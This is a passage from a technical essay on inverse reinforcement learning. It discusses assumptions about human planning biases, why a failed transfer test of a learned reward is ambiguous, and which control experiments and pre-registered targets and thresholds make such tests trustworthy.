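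Examining the demonstrator's internal workings might provide another kind of evidence, though it would also need interpretation. In one of their examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a hand that only four tens can beat. Bob is playing very confidently, but Alice doesn't fold. Perhaps she wants his money and has worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or perhaps she wants to flatter Bob by losing, and his confidence has convinced her that he will win. If Alice were a program, one could check whether it computed the chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. This would work only if the program's variables meant what their names suggested, and the corresponding parts of a human brain aren't labelled.

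### Assumptions about people, and other kinds of feedback

Hardly anyone believes that taxi drivers want to arrive late and fail at it, so the practical question is how much we have to assume about people to rule out explanations like that, and whether the same assumptions also rule out more ordinary mistakes. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) tried to learn the planner from data along with the reward. It first assumes that a person plans in the same way in similar environments. This limits the possible planners but doesn't rule out the anti-rational one, because that planner is also consistent across environments.

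They therefore add one of two assumptions. The first is that the person is close to optimal, which rules out an anti-rational planner. The second is that the learner knows the person's reward in some tasks, so it can learn from those tasks how the person plans and use that to infer the reward in others.

Shah and colleagues compared learning a demonstrator's planner with assuming one, using simulated demonstrators with known biases, such as overconfidence or a short planning horizon, in small navigation tasks. Learning the planner could give better rewards than assuming the wrong one. However, they represented the planner with a neural network that planned less accurately than an exact calculation, and the loss from this inaccuracy was larger than the gain from learning the biases. They recommend combining data with what is already known about human biases.

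Assuming that people are close to optimal also doesn't stop a learner from inferring false preferences from their smaller mistakes. The driver who takes the ring road because of a false belief about bridge queues loses only four minutes a trip. This is close enough to optimal to fit the assumption, but the learner still infers a dislike of bridges. Knowing the driver's reward in other tasks would help more, provided the driver makes the same kind of mistake in them.

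Skalse and colleagues suggest that combining data sources may also remove some of the ambiguity each leaves on its own. For example, an interviewer could ask the driver to choose between the two routes with both travel times guaranteed. This would separate a false belief from a fear of bridges, much as showing the live crossing time would.

To interpret the answers, the learner still has to assume that people usually choose what they prefer when they know the outcomes. An anti-rational driver would violate this assumption too. But it is easier to accept than the assumption that people plan well in traffic, because the interview doesn't require them to plan.

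### Why a failure is ambiguous

A failed test is ambiguous in a different way, because a correct reward can fail the test too. Suppose the delivery robot, trained on its learned reward in the changed building, never reaches the charger. The reward may be wrong, perhaps because it favours the blocked corridor, or the learning algorithm may be too weak to find the long way round.

The second possibility matters because a failure teaches the experimenter very little when the algorithm is weak. Under the invented probabilities, failing the wall test with a good algorithm raises the probability of the corridor reward from 0.40 to 0.86. If the algorithm is so weak that the true and old-room rewards each pass only 30% of the time and the corridor reward 5%, a failure raises the probability of the corridor reward only to 0.48 and lowers that of the true reward only from 0.20 to about 0.18.

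A weak algorithm can also hide an error in the reward. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes an agent that plans with a model of its environment and a biased model of the reward. Improving its model of the environment could make the outcome worse, because the agent would pursue the wrong goal more competently. When the true reward is known, repeating a failed test with a stronger algorithm can therefore help identify the cause. If the true return rises, the first algorithm was probably too weak. If the learned return rises while the true return falls, the error is in the learned reward.

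Langosco and colleagues similarly distinguish an agent that pursues the wrong goal from one that can no longer do anything sensible. They calculate the probability that a path came from an agent with some goal rather than from a policy with none. In a small grid world, this probability was 0.9999 for an agent that went to the goal's old location and 0.07 for one that got stuck. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments. An easier check in a transfer test is to score the failed agent with the learned reward, as in Tien and colleagues' experiments.

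If the robot does score well, there may still be more than one reason. It may have found a false reward in a state that the demonstrations never covered, perhaps beside a window in the right corridor. More data from the right corridor would correct this error. More trips down the left corridor would neither correct it nor resolve an ambiguity that comes from the source dynamics.

A learned reward may also fail a transfer test because its inputs no longer indicate the same things in the new environment. Suppose a robot's learned reward detects the charger by a bright patch in the camera image, and the new building has a shiny lift door. The robot goes to the door and waits there. The demonstrations may have shown clearly that the charger was the goal, and the fault is in how the reward detects it. A new camera or an input that identifies chargers directly would then help more than a new IRL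 algorithm.

### Controls

An experimenter can check most of these explanations by training or running another agent. The table lists four controls and the results that should make the experimenter reconsider the transfer test.

| Control | Result | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| New agent trained on the true reward in the target | Fails | The algorithm is too weak or the target too hard, so a failure says little about the learned reward |
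| Policy copied from the demonstrations, used in the target | Succeeds | The target was too similar to the source to require a reward |
| New agent trained on the learned reward in the source | Fails | The reward can't train a beginner even there, so the change of environment isn't the main problem |
| New agent trained on an uninformative reward in the target | Succeeds | The set-up of the task produces the behaviour without help from the demonstrations |

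The last control is needed because an agent can learn a surprising amount from a constant reward. A robot that receives −1 per step learns to reach its goal quickly if reaching it ends the episode, and one that receives +1 per step learns to stay upright if falling over ends the episode. A learned reward that is negative nearly everywhere could therefore pass the first kind of test even if its finer details were meaningless. In Gui and Doshi's scratching task, the equivalent control would be an agent trained on the hand-written bonus alone.

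When the demonstrator is a person, nobody can train an agent on the true reward. An experimenter can still check the algorithm with a hand-written reward known to produce good behaviour in the target. To score the agent trained on the learned reward, the experimenter needs people who can recognise a good result and weren't involved in inferring the reward.

A transfer test should repeat both reward learning and agent training. Training five agents on one learned reward shows how much the outcome depends on chance in agent training, but the IRL algorithm might return a different reward on another run. The half-cheetah experiment in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* repeated both stages, but its 50 scores for each setting are not independent, because agents trained on the same flawed reward may all fail.

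Researchers can get a misleading pass by trying many targets and reporting only the successes. If a wrong reward has a 10% chance of passing in any one target, a researcher who tries 20 independent targets has an 88% chance of finding at least one pass. Adjusting a method until its target scores improve can have the same effect, though less obviously. It is safer for someone else to choose the targets before anyone has seen how the learned reward performs. That person should know the task well enough to list what always occurred together in the demonstrations, such as the charger, its room and its green light, and include targets that separate them.

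The same person should set the score that counts as a pass. With a threshold of 50% of the true-reward score, for example, Fu and colleagues' disabled-ant result would have counted as a failure.
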